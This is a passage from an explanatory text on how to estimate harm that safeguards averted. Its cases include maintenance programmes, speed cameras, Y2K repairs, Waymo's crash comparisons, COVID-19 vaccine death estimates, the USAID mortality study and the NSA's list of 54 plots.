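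If the problem is that voters don't know about the work, publicity should help. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran Project Impact, which gave communities grants of up to $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this evidence only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

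### Getting out of the trap

Any organisation that restores upkeep will see its results get worse before they improve. The chemicals company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. A team there turned a simulation of the problem into an exercise, similar to a board game, in which staff ran a plant for a few simulated years. Players who kept cutting maintenance did well until their machines began to fail. Costs rose at first for those who invested in maintenance, and later fell.

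Repenning and Sterman report that maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that joined the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Plants with keener managers were probably quicker to join, which would explain part of the difference.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 stopping the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The team's members had known how to do this for eight years. The refinery's own staff supplied many of these figures. BP had meanwhile announced that it would close the site, so fear for their jobs may also have motivated them.

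### Remedies and their weaknesses

The most direct remedy is to protect upkeep time, so that a supervisor who is behind on production cannot use it. Rahmandad and colleagues recommend protecting investment in capability from cuts in bad periods. However, crews may sit idle during protected hours or log upkeep they haven't done. A real emergency may also justify using the hours for production, which a company can allow if it requires crews to make them up. A crew that skips four hours of upkeep this month does four extra next month, and the manager's report shows the hours still outstanding. If a manager leaves with 200 hours outstanding, the company can then see the shortfall.

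A longer review period helps only if it is longer than the delay. In the crew example, the manager who cut upkeep is 2% ahead after 12 months, level after 15 and 6% behind after 24. But a company that waits two years to judge a manager also keeps a bad one for two years, and by then prices, staff and machines may have changed too. A quicker method is to keep the annual review and check the trend in monthly output, because a fall from 39 to 33 over the year is a warning whatever the total.

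Deferred pay makes managers wait for part of their bonus until later results are in. Suppose a manager earns £1,000 for each unit above 420, so that cutting upkeep earns about £9,400. If the company holds back half and cancels it when output falls in the second year, the manager still keeps £4,700 for damaging the plant. The company therefore has to hold back all of the gain, and ideally more. Staff also value money less when it comes late and depends on a successor's decisions. That dependence adds luck to the manager's pay, so the reward should be weaker, as in the bonus model. Deferral works better for managers who stay in one post for years than for those who move every 18 months.

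Finally, a company can review units that had no breakdown as well as those that did. Most organisations investigate only after a breakdown, which gives a manager like Lind no chance to explain what the crew did. Suppose investigators find overdue inspections at eight of ten plants that had a serious breakdown, and at seven of ten picked at random from those that didn't. The backlog is then a poor explanation for the breakdowns, though it may still need fixing. Investigators who visited only the first ten plants would be tempted to blame it.

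On visits to both kinds of plant, investigators should ask what the crew postponed, what nearly failed and who caught it. Including both kinds doubles the number of visits, and investigators who know that a plant has had a good year may judge it too leniently. So an engineer who hasn't seen the breakdown figures can first inspect the machines and read the maintenance log. A quiet year may be luck, so any credit should be based on the work the engineer finds.

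## Reading a record with no accidents in it

Ten years without a boiler explosion could mean that a plant's inspections work, that its boilers were never likely to explode, or that the inspections are useless and the plant has been lucky. A clean record helps distinguish between these explanations only if it would be much more likely under some of them than under others.

### What ten clean years are worth

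Suppose the yearly risk of an explosion is 5% without inspections and 1% with inspections that work. The chance of ten clean years is then:

- 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% if the inspections work
- 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% if they are useless

A decade without accidents is therefore only 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 times as likely if the inspections work as if they don't. An evaluator who initially gave the inspections a 50% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance.

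Each further clean year multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.042, so it takes about 73 of them to reach odds of 20 to 1. Ten similar plants could provide the same evidence in a little over seven years, but only if their risks are independent. If all ten bought their safety valves from the same supplier, their records would be weaker evidence.

An explosion is much stronger evidence than a clean year. It is five times as likely in a given year with useless inspections as with good ones, so one explosion offsets the evidence from about 39 clean years. But it doesn't prove that the inspections are useless, because a plant with good inspections still has a 10% chance of an explosion in a decade.

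Another possible explanation is that the boilers run at too low a pressure to explode. In the table, each explanation starts out equally likely.

| Explanation | Yearly risk | Chance of 10 clean years | Belief after 10 | Belief after 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections work | 1% | 90% | 36% | 32% |
| No threat | 0% | 100% | 40% | 66% |
| Luck | 5% | 60% | 24% | 2% |

A long record without accidents nearly rules out luck, but it also makes it seem more likely that there was never a threat. However long the record gets, it can't show that the inspections were needed. Evidence of a threat has to come from elsewhere, such as similar plants without inspections or the faults that inspectors found.

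### The rule of three

A clean record limits how high the risk could be. If the risk in each trial is p, the chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The rule of three uses this value as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk after n trials without an event.

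The approximation is good when n is above 30. For ten clean years the exact limit is 26%, so the plant's record is compatible with an average of one explosion every four years. It would take about 300 clean years to show that the yearly risk is below 1%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

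The best estimate of the risk can be far below this limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Someone who had expected the new agent to be about as safe, and had been 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, should now estimate the risk at about 0.02%.

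Using the upper limit to be cautious can also backfire by making a serious illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. With the upper limit of 3/13,000 as the test's false-alarm rate, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2%. With the rate that Winkler and colleagues thought most reasonable, 1 in 14,000, it was about 5%.

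The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. A surgeon who never hears from patients after they go home could report no late complications in 1,000 operations.

### How many cases a comparison needs

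Comparing units that have a safeguard with units that don't is better than studying one clean record, but rare harms require very large groups. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 1,000 patients and a new check would halve that to 1 in 2,000. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the check and p₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (its power). With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005, n is about 47,000.

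Suppose a hospital tried the check on 5,000 patients and compared them with 5,000 patients who didn't get it. On average, it would expect 2.5 harmed patients with the check and five without. But there is nearly a one in four chance that the group with the check would have at least as many harmed patients as the other group, and the hospital might then abandon a check that works.

If the harm is ten times rarer, the study groups have to be about ten times larger. Either way, the study needs about 70 harmed patients in total to detect a halving of the rate. Hospitals that together see two such patients a year would need 35 years to reach that number.

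### Speed cameras after a bad year

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and credit a safeguard with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Organisations often install safeguards after an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year tends to follow whatever they do. This is regression to the mean, which also explains why a manager promoted for a top score usually scores lower the next year.

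Suppose a council has 100 stretches of road that each average four accidents every three years. By chance, about five of them will have eight or more in any three-year period. If the council puts speed cameras on those five, accidents there will on average fall by more than half over the next three years, even if the cameras have no effect.

British guidelines did use thresholds like this. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, report that a new camera site needed at least eight injury accidents per kilometre in three years, and at least four fatal or serious ones. To correct for the effect, they combined each site's record with a prediction based on its traffic and the type of road:

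expected accidents = w × predicted + (1 − w) × recorded, where w = 1/(1 + predicted/K)

K is larger when similar roads have similar accident rates, which gives the prediction more weight. For one common type of road, K was 1.9. With that K, if the prediction is four accidents and nine were recorded at the site, the prediction's weight, w, is 0.32 and the expected number is 7.4. If there are then five accidents, the fall is 32% from the expected 7.4, not 44% from the recorded nine.

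Mountain and colleagues applied this method to 62 fixed cameras on 30 mph roads. Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, made a rougher correction to the results of a national evaluation. The York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) include a Newcastle University report that lists earlier studies of mobile cameras. The corrected figures below also allow for national trends.

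| Cameras | What the study counted | Fall before correction | Fall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 30 mph roads (Mountain and colleagues) | Fatal and serious accidents | 34% | 11% |
| Fixed, 30 mph roads (Mountain and colleagues) | All injury accidents | 26% | 25% |
| Fixed, urban (Allsop) | Deaths and serious injuries | 47% | 30% |
| Mobile, urban (Allsop) | Deaths and serious injuries | 35% | 10% |
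| Mobile, Northumbria (York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership) | Casualties | 32% | 7% |
| Mobile, North Yorkshire (York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership) | Casualties | 28% | 20% |

In the study of 62 cameras, the correction removed most of the fall in fatal and serious accidents but hardly any of the fall in all injury accidents. Serious accidents are rarer, so luck has more influence on the count. After the correction, the 25% fall in all injury accidents was statistically significant, but the 11% fall in fatal and serious accidents was not. Average speeds also fell by 4.4 mph. The cameras probably did make these roads safer, though about a fifth of the 25% fall came from drivers switching to other routes, where they may have had accidents instead.

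Allsop argued that such corrections can go too far, and quoted one analyst as saying, "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it". Engineers and police chose camera sites partly for their history of speeding crashes, so these sites were probably more dangerous than the ordinary roads used to make the prediction. If so, accidents there would have fallen less than predicted without a camera.

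Older records can help to settle this. In four areas, fatal and serious cases at future camera sites rose from 757 in one three-year period to 910 in the next, the baseline period, while nationally they were falling by about 3.5% a year. An evaluator who compared the results only with the 910 would have overstated the benefit. The Newcastle team's latest study of North Yorkshire corrected for this using each site's earlier history, and still found 36% fewer casualties.

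Luck can also make a good safeguard look harmful. Newspapers listed the "worst" cameras, where serious accidents had risen after installation, but Mountain and colleagues point out that a period with unusually few accidents beforehand could produce the same rise.

### The year 2000 problem

Many computer programs written in the twentieth century stored years as two digits. When 1999 ended, such a program might read "00" as 1900 and then miscalculate a pension, reject a credit card or stop working. Companies and governments spent years looking for these faults, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People have since argued about whether the work prevented a disaster or the danger was never serious.

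Nobody knows exactly what the Y2K work cost. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) gives about $100 billion for the United States, and cites worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* puts British spending at about £20 billion. The money paid for checking and rewriting code, replacing old systems and testing the results. Many organisations also had to list their computer systems, often for the first time. Some just set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

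The Senate committee collected hundreds of reports of failures but could not verify them all. About $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, a military satellite system failed, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. In France, more than 15% of small businesses reportedly had trouble with their finance, personnel or production systems. Some repairs caused new faults. In Manatee County, Florida, 20,000 customers got their utility bills a month late after changes meant to prevent the problem.

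Defenders of the spending often cite the preparedness paradox. When preparation prevents a disaster, people see little damage, conclude that the danger was small, and decide that the preparation was unnecessary. This does happen, but it is not evidence that any particular preparation worked, because the same argument could be used after a quiet year to defend a useless safeguard against an imaginary threat.

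### The sceptics' case

Many experts had predicted serious trouble in countries that started preparing for Y2K late, and it did not come. This is better evidence for the sceptics than the quiet night alone. According to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report from the time, Paraguay's coordinator had expected martial law, and the US State Department had issued a travel advisory covering Russia and three of its neighbours. A representative of an international banking group said, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts". The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* suggests that the public may have been partly conned, since Russia, China and small African nations spent little and had few problems.

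One important forecast was also far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, to fail. By the end of 1999, testing pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, or ten chips in a million instead of 20,000 to 30,000.

Many of those who raised the alarm about Y2K also profited from it. In ERP Today's *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?*, Ross Anderson of Cambridge University recalls that vendors did great business from the hype and that the media had little interest in reassurance, though he did not dismiss the problem. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) credited thousands of dedicated people with keeping the failures small, but asked whether the world had needed to spend nearly £400 billion.

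### What comparing countries can show

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up with United Nations backing to coordinate Y2K preparations, compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, yet outcomes looked similar. Because of the adjustment, the smaller number of computers in poorer countries can't alone explain this pattern, although their systems may also have been simpler and less connected.

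Part of the gap in spending comes from falling prices. In 1996 experts put repairs at $1 to $2 per line of code, but automatic tools later cut this to a few cents. If the higher spender paid $1 a line and the lower spender paid three cents, a ratio of 159 to 1 in spending could mean only about 5 to 1 in work done. Some low figures were also wrong. Computer Weekly reports that the £1.6 million critics cited as the Italian government's spending covered only the running costs of its coordinating body.

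Low spenders also benefited from work that others had paid for. Software companies sent corrected versions to customers everywhere, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out, and multinational companies repaired their own sites abroad. Bulgaria's experience therefore can't show what would have happened if nobody had done the work. At most, the comparison suggests that some countries could have spent less by waiting. But not every country could have waited, because late starters relied on tools and test results from early ones.

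The outcomes are uncertain too. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Companies and governments had no reason to publicise their failures. A country could therefore have had many small failures and still appear to have had none.

Comparing users of the same software is more informative. Some shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade lost access to its accounts. One American state reportedly left three of its computers unrepaired, and they shut down when the date changed. These are only a few cases, but they show that the fault was real and that the repairs mattered. They also suggest that widespread neglect would have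 caused many billing, payroll and record-keeping failures at once, which could have been very expensive. They don't support the predictions that power grids would collapse.

The evidence therefore supports the spending on repairs to important business systems much more strongly than it supports the spending as a whole. The Senate committee judged all the spending necessary, but it had spent two years urging people to prepare, and it based its judgement on what experts had believed in 1998 and early 1999. Those beliefs are a fair basis for judging the decision to test the chips, since nobody knew then how few would fail, but a weaker basis for judging any money that organisations spent on chips after the tests had found no faults.

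An organisation facing a similar problem can collect better evidence before it starts repairs. It can copy a sample of its systems, set the clocks forward on the copies, and record what breaks and how long staff take to work around it. Once engineers have repaired every system, they can run this test only if someone kept unrepaired copies.

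## Estimating how much harm was averted

An unrepaired copy of a computer system shows directly what would have happened without the repairs. Most safeguards allow no such comparison, so an evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual from data on other people, other places or other years.

### Five ways to build a counterfactual

The methods below run roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Method | Where the counterfactual comes from | What it assumes |
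|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Units that a lottery left without the safeguard | The safeguard is the only thing treated differently, and one group's results don't affect the other's |
| Staggered introduction | Units still waiting for the safeguard | Both groups would have changed by the same amount without it |
| Matched benchmark | Similar people or places outside the programme | The match covers everything important that affects the risk |
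| Regression on past data | An equation fitted to records with more and less of the safeguard | The equation has the right form and omits nothing that affects both the safeguard and the harm |
| Simulation | A model of how the harm arises, run without the safeguard | The mechanism and the inputs are right, including how people would have behaved |

Suppose a company with 200 plants draws lots to choose 100 for a new inspection scheme. If those plants then have 300 breakdowns and the others have 500, the scheme averted about 200 breakdowns. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. A Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening also assigned women at random. But measuring an effect on rare harms requires very large groups, and staff may refuse to withhold a safeguard they believe in.

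A company that wants every plant to have the scheme can start some plants a year before the others and compare the two groups. Say breakdowns fall from 500 to 350 at the early plants and from 520 to 470 at the waiting plants. The estimated effect is (350 − 500) − (470 − 520) = −100, or 100 breakdowns averted. Regression to the mean would exaggerate this figure if the company started with plants that had just had a bad year.

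The same subtraction works with a comparison group that never joins the programme. *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries* applies it to the American HIV programme PEPFAR, and estimates that in 2007 the programme's countries had 1.69 fewer deaths per 1,000 people than the trend in comparison countries implied. By 2020 the two groups had converged on the same death rate, so the PEPFAR countries had started with a higher one. Some of their improvement might have happened without the programme, as severe epidemics passed their peak.

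The order in the table is only a guide. A good benchmark can be more reliable than a trial in which half the participants dropped out.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo (2026) compares its driverless taxis with human drivers in five American urban areas. It reports that over 220 million miles to the end of March 2026, its cars were in 47 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been, a 94% reduction. These figures imply that human drivers would have been in about 50 such crashes and Waymo's cars were in about three.

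The company calculates the expected number in three steps.

1. It takes police records of crashes, and estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways.
2. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes.
3. It multiplies the resulting rate by its own mileage. The rate to March was 0.23 crashes per million miles, and 0.23 × 220.6 is about 50.

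If crashes happen independently, a count of three is compatible with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8. Those are 1% and 18% of the 50 crashes expected at the human rate, so chance alone leaves a range of 82% to 99% for the reduction.

A later Waymo update covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes, a reduction of 55, which implies that 58 were expected and three were again observed. The uncertainty due to chance narrows slightly, to a range of 85% to 99%.

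The benchmark also changed between the two updates. The human rate for San Francisco fell from 0.44 to 0.39 crashes per million miles, and the rate for Phoenix fell from 0.12 to 0.10. With the March city rates, the June mileage would imply about 63 expected crashes instead of 58. Waymo reweights the benchmark as its cars spread to different streets, which may explain the difference. The choice of benchmark hardly changes the percentage reduction, but it does change the estimated number of averted crashes.

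Several other choices affect the result:

- **Late records.** Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report does, and it marks a case as unknown until it gets the report. If two unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count would be five and the reduction 91%.
- **Unreported human crashes.** Waymo raises the human rate for injuries of any severity, because about 32% of such crashes never reach the police. Its cars had 82% fewer of them. Without the correction, the figure would be about 74%. The company makes no such correction for serious crashes, which probably understates its advantage there.
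- **Which humans.** The average driver includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, but no equivalent comparison with sober drivers or human taxi drivers exists.
- **Driving conditions.** The human mileage data are yearly averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its cities also have little snow.
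- **Vehicles or crashes.** An average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so it has to compare them with human-driven vehicles in crashes. Anyone who used the number of human crashes instead would expect only 32 serious ones, not 58.

Quartz reports broader concerns from outsiders. Analysts note that there have been few severe crashes and that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and critics want more independent studies. But Waymo publishes the data behind its figures and must report its crashes to the federal regulator, so others can repeat the calculation.

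The estimated rate for human drivers would have to be more than six times too high to account for the whole reduction, and none of these problems looks nearly that large. Waymo's cars are therefore very probably safer than the average driver on the same city streets.

The estimate of 55 averted crashes is less certain than the 95% reduction, because it assumes that a human would otherwise have driven all of those miles. If people would otherwise have walked, taken a train or stayed at home for half the miles, human drivers would have had about 29 serious crashes instead of 58, and Waymo would have averted 26.

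Waymo has not driven enough miles to detect a difference in deaths, so it includes them in its count of serious crashes and does not report them separately. If human drivers on these streets were in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, we would expect 2.7 over Waymo's mileage, and a fleet no safer than humans would still have about a 7% chance of having none. Results for single cities are also uncertain. In Atlanta, the cars had no serious crashes up to March, against 1.2 expected. That is a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

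### Two estimates for COVID-19 vaccines

In 2022, Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year (range 13.7 to 15.9 million). John Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024 (range 1.4 to 4.0 million), according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. The later estimate equals about one death averted for every 5,400 doses.

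The gap between the two estimates is wider than their totals suggest. Ioannidis and colleagues attributed 57% of their total to the period after the Omicron variant appeared, around the end of the year Watson's estimate covers. They estimated that vaccines had averted only about 1.1 million deaths before then, roughly a thirteenth of Watson's figure.

Watson's team simulated how the virus spreads. They adjusted the simulation until it reproduced the deaths that countries had reported, then removed the vaccines and ran it again. In the second run more people caught the virus and passed it on, so the estimate of averted deaths also covered people who never had a dose. When the team fitted the simulation to excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the usual number, the estimate rose to 19.8 million.

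Ioannidis and colleagues did not simulate an epidemic. They divided the world's population into groups, mainly by age and by whether people had been infected before vaccination. For each group they multiplied four numbers:

deaths averted = people vaccinated × share infected × deaths per infection × protection against death

Small disagreements about these inputs multiply. If 60% of 100 million vaccinated older people would otherwise have caught the virus, 1% of those infected would have died, and the vaccine prevented 90% of those deaths, it averted 540,000 deaths. If the figures are instead 30%, 0.5% and 75%, it averted 112,500. The results differ by nearly a factor of five, even though no input differs by more than a factor of two.

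Three assumptions do most to separate the published estimates.

- **Spread.** The simulation credits vaccines with slowing the epidemic. Multiplying fixed infection rates leaves this out, which makes the lower estimate too low to the extent that vaccines reduced transmission.
- **Behaviour.** Watson's team assumed that people and governments would have acted as they did with vaccines available. In reality, mounting deaths would probably have led to more caution and longer lockdowns. The higher estimate is therefore probably too high as a count of deaths, although longer lockdowns would have been a harm too.
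- **Severity and protection.** Ioannidis and colleagues assumed fewer deaths per infection, and protection that weakened once Omicron arrived.

Nobody can observe how many people would have died in 2021 without vaccines, so there is no direct way to check which estimate is closer. The published ranges are far apart, so at least one of them leaves out most of the real uncertainty. Each range reflects uncertainty in the inputs to its own method, but not the possibility that the other method was right. Both estimates put the number of lives saved in the millions. This is enough to justify offering vaccines to older people, who received most of the benefit, but not to settle how much a campaign among the young was worth.

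### Did USAID prevent 92 million deaths?

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had managed most American foreign aid. That summer a study in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, estimated that the agency's funding had prevented 91,839,663 deaths between 2001 and 2021. It projected that the cuts would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030. In Michigan Public's *Study* (2025), James Macinko, one of the researchers, admitted that the estimate of deaths prevented had surprised the team.

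The researchers used a regression on records from 133 countries.

1. They sorted each country's years into four levels of USAID funding per person, from under $2 to over $7.
2. They compared each country's death rate with its own rate in other years, allowing for income, sanitation, health spending and other factors.
3. At the highest level of funding, the death rate was 15% lower than at the lowest, with a 95% range of 7% to 22%.
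4. They set all USAID funding to zero in the equation and added up the extra deaths that it predicted.

The published interval for the total is 85.7 to 98.3 million, or about 7% either way. This is narrow given that the range for the 15% effect spans a factor of three. If the total were proportional to that effect, it could be anywhere from about 43 million to 135 million.

Even a correct interval of this kind would account only for sampling error. As a comment published by the CFA Institute points out, such an interval assumes the model is right. It doesn't allow for the chance that the researchers left out an important cause or chose the wrong type of equation.

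A sceptical blogger's attempt to reproduce the result gives some idea of how much those choices matter. The blogger rebuilt the data for 129 countries and ran a simpler regression without the control variables. High funding was associated with about 14% fewer deaths, close to the published result. With another standard type of regression, which allows death counts to vary more, the effect fell to 5% and was no longer statistically significant. Sorting countries into funding levels separately for each year gave 6%, also not significant.

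The blogger suspected that the researchers had chosen their methods to get a strong result. A commenter correctly replied that removing the controls makes a real effect harder to detect, so mixed results from the simpler test are not evidence that the researchers did this. The researchers had also reported several checks of their own. The reproduction shows that an evaluator has to take doubt about the model seriously, but it does not refute the study.

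This doubt can be included in the calculation. Suppose an evaluator thinks two models equally plausible, one giving 92 million averted deaths and the other 33 million, each with a standard error of 3.2 million. The variances add:

total variance = variance within each model + variance between models = 3.2² + 29.5² ≈ 880

The combined standard error is about 30 million (the square root of 3.2² + 29.5²). Almost all of it comes from not knowing which model is right, which accounts for the 29.5 million. A larger sample would reduce only the sampling error of 3.2 million.

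### The critics' objections

The statistician and risk manager Aaron Brown compared the estimate with the fall in deaths worldwide. In Reason's *Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?*, he calculated that 79 million more people would have died by 2021 if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level. USAID could hardly have prevented more deaths than all causes of progress combined. A critic pointed out that the world's population had aged, so the death rate would have risen if there had been no progress. In Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026), Brown accepted this and raised the total to 160 million. He still considered USAID's resulting share, 58%, absurd.

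The fall in deaths is a useful check, but it is not a strict upper limit on the number averted. If breakdowns at a plant fall from 10 to 9 as its machines age, and there would have been 15 without maintenance, then maintenance averted 6 breakdowns even though the total fell by only 1. HIV deaths in Africa were still rising in 2001, so holding death rates at that year's level may understate how many people would have died without treatment. Still, an estimate equal to more than half of all progress needs much stronger evidence than a regression can provide.

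Brown's objection about other donors is harder to answer. Countries that receive a lot of aid from USAID also tend to receive a lot from other donors, so the regression may attribute the effects of those donors' aid to USAID. A 2026 study from the same research institutions found that high levels of aid from all donors were associated with 23% fewer deaths. According to Reason, USAID provided about a sixth of that aid, yet the earlier study credited it with a 15% reduction. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, a related forecast, treats the two results as consistent. They could be if both regressions largely measure the effect of the same combined aid, but then USAID was not solely responsible for the 15% reduction.

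The projections are also hard to reconcile. According to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, the newer study forecasts 9.4 million deaths by 2030 if current cuts by all donors continue, fewer than the 14 million that the earlier study forecast from the loss of USAID. The studies cover different countries and assume different patterns of cuts, which may explain part of the difference.

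Brown also objects that the researchers controlled for things that aid pays for, such as piped water. If USAID lays pipes and clean water saves lives, controlling for piped water leaves out part of the agency's benefit. Other controls could push the estimate up, so it is unclear whether the overall estimate is too high or too low. The researchers had not committed to particular controls in a published plan, which makes it harder to rule out that they chose controls that gave a favourable result.

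### Lower estimates, gross and net

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimated the lives saved by each programme and added them up. For HIV, it assumed that about 8% of the 20.6 million people taking US-funded drugs would die each year without treatment, which gives 1.6 million lives saved a year. Adding the estimates for vaccines, tuberculosis, malaria and emergency relief brings the total to 3.3 million a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.6 million.

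The *Lancet* total averages 4.4 million a year for USAID alone. The think tank's 3.3 million a year covers all American aid at recent levels of spending. Spending was much lower in the early 2000s, so the think tank's method would give a considerably smaller total for the two decades.

These are gross figures, which count every life that an American-funded service saved. A net figure subtracts the lives that someone else would have saved. If the United States pays for 1,000 vaccine doses that save three lives, but the recipient country would have bought 300 of the doses itself, the gross figure is 3 and the net figure is 2.1.

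Gross and net estimates can differ widely. For vaccines, the Center for Global Development estimates 502,000 lives saved a year gross and 19,000 net. The net figure comes from research comparing countries that introduced each vaccine at different times. But for HIV and malaria the net estimates are higher than the gross ones, e.g. 2.9 million against 1.6 million for HIV. This may be because the programmes had wider benefits, such as preventing transmission from mother to child, or because the comparisons between countries exaggerate their effects.

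Estimates of the damage from the cuts also depend on the baseline. The Center for Global Development (2025) multiplied the money cut by the lives saved per dollar. It estimated about 510,000 deaths in 2025 when it compared spending with 2023, and about 1 million when it used 2024. Based on commitments to future spending, it estimated 670,000 to 1.6 million deaths a year. The *Lancet* study had projected 1.8 million deaths for 2025. The think tank warned that all such figures remain guesswork without data from the clinics and households affected.

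The evidence supports the claim that American aid was saving a very large number of lives, probably millions a year on a gross basis, but it does not support a total of 92 million for USAID or an interval of 7% around that figure.

### The 54 plots

Government agencies benefit from reporting large figures for averted harm, and secrecy can make the figures impossible to check. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Officials defended the agency's surveillance with a list of 54 terrorism cases, which supporters soon described as 54 plots that the NSA had stopped.

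The list of 54 cases combined two programmes, one that collected phone records in bulk and another that collected the emails and other communications of foreigners abroad. Only 12 of the cases involved phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the phone programme with access to classified files and published its report in January 2014.

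For those cases, the board asked what the records had added to what investigators already knew or could have found by other means. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It also found no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the phone records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

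In several other cases, the records confirmed facts the FBI already had or suggested that a foreign plot had no American connection. This may have saved investigators time, but that is not the same as stopping an attack. The officials' list was a gross count of cases to which surveillance had contributed something, but the public took it as a net count of attacks that would otherwise have happened.

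Congress was deciding whether to keep the bulk collection of phone records while the FBI kept its other powers, so the right figure is the records' extra contribution. Defenders could reply that it is unfair to judge the records alone because they overlapped with the FBI's ordinary methods, like Lind's new bearing and the automatic cut-out, but that would be a good argument only against abolishing both. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Combining this programme with the foreign communications programme had hidden the difference between them. The board's later report on the foreign communications programme was much more favourable, and credited it with the first lead in about 30 cases.

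### What an averted-harm figure should disclose

A reader needs enough information to dispute the figure. Lind's annual report could provide it in one table.

| What to disclose | Lind's entry |
|---|---|
| The default | The same plant under ordinary management |
| Expected and recorded harm | 100 hours of lost production expected, none recorded |
| Where the expected figure comes from | Ten breakdowns a year at similar plants, lasting ten hours each |
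| The range from chance | 70 to 100 hours averted, because a year with no breakdowns is compatible with an average of up to three |
| The result under another reasonable default | 40 hours, if the plant had performed like Ward's |
| Other safeguards that may share the credit | Automatic cut-outs on four machines |
| Harm that the records would miss | Stoppages of under ten minutes |
| Who can check it | Head office, from the machines' own sensors |

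Evaluators should report the result under another default next to the main figure, because changing the default often changes the estimate more than chance does. They should also state whether the figure is gross or net. Lind's 100 hours are net of what an ordinary manager would have achieved, but they still include any breakdowns that the cut-outs alone would have prevented.

Rounding also matters, because a figure such as 91,839,663 looks like a count even though its first digit is in doubt. If an evaluator can't fill in a row, the report should keep it and mark it "unknown", so that the budget committee can decide whether to pay for the missing evidence.

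## Testing a safeguard when the harm is too rare to count

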